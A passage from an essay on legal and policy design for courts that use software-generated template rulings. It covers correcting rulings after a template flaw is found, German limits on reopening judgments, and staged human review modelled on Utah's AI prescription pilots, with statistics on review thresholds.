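Once a court finds a flaw in a template, it should correct every ruling the flaw affected, including rulings for people who never complained. Software makes this much easier than for ordinary judgments. If the court has saved the extracted facts, the group and the version of the text for each ruling, it can rerun all the cases with the corrected template and send judges only the cases whose outcome changes.

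The main obstacle is that courts normally can't reopen a final judgment just because it was wrong, since people need to be able to rely on it. In Germany, if no appeal is available, a party can complain that the court ignored their right to be heard, but only within two weeks of learning of the violation and no more than a year after the ruling. A passenger whose runway log the software overlooked could file this complaint in time. It wouldn't help if an audit found the problem 18 months after the ruling, or if the court had read everything but applied the wrong law.

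A legislature that allows template rulings on a large scale should therefore create a power to reopen them. Reopening is fairly easy if the state won, because it can refund 4,000 parking fines. It is harder if a flawed template wrongly gave 4,000 passengers €400 each, because they did nothing wrong and have probably spent the money. It might be fairer to let them keep it and have the state repay the airlines €1.6 million, since the state chose to use the template. This would also give the justice ministry a reason to pay for audits. Kola and colleagues note that public authorities, developers and system operators could all blame each other for an error in Spain's payment orders, and they want the law to place responsibility clearly on the public authorities.

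### Loosening the review in stages

A new system needs more review than one with a long record, so a court could check every ruling at first and fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is testing this approach with medical prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 5 October 2026) reports that the state allowed a company, Nolla Health, to prescribe acne treatments by AI, with physicians reviewing its work in three stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the review schedule.

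| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The AI can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance, much as a fixed-text system chooses between paragraphs. It doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in earlier cases.

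By the rule of three, even if the physician agrees with all of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3 per cent. After 600 prescriptions without any disagreement, the upper limit would be 0.5 per cent. So the first stage can reveal a badly broken system but can't show that a good one is safe enough to be checked only by weekly samples. Most of the evidence has to come from the second stage, when patients already have their prescriptions.

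Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, also has pass marks, set by the Utah Department of Commerce. The AI passes the first stage if physicians agree with it on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. It passes the second if they agree on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Physicians check the first group in advance and the second afterwards, then review a random sample each month. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would pass the first stage about 13 per cent of the time, but it would very probably fail the second, where it would have about 30 disagreements.

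These pass marks measure agreement, which a tired physician can produce by approving everything. Physicians and judges should therefore make their own decision before they see the AI's, at least in the first stage.

Stages also leave open who decides when to move to the next one. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension of the state's Doctronic pilot, and the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. It invited the board to look at the data with officials as it came in, but the board has only an advisory role. In a court, the judges should decide whether to reduce the review, because a ministry that hopes to save money has an interest in moving on early.

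Courts can't directly copy Nolla's second stage, in which a physician who disagrees with the previous day's prescription can contact the patient and change the cream. A German court is bound by its own judgment once it has issued it, so a next-day review would come too late. The court could complete the daily review before sending anything, or a legislature could let it withdraw a template ruling within, say, two weeks. Courts should probably also stay in each stage for longer, because someone who has wrongly lost a case may never find out, whereas a patient notices if a cream doesn't work and can go back to a doctor.

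If the law requires a judge to sign off on every case, the stages can determine how much the judge reads before signing. For the first 300 files, judges could decide each case before opening the draft. For the next 1,500, they could read the whole file alongside the draft. After that, they might read only the draft, its sources and anything the party wrote in their own words, while auditors fully re-examine a random sample and every case from the rare groups.

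The schedule should also require the court to return to full review if an audit finds a serious error that could repeat, and to continue until it knows the cause. The court should do the same when the developer replaces the language model, even if the new one scores better on every test, because the 1,800 files that judges checked were evidence about the old model.
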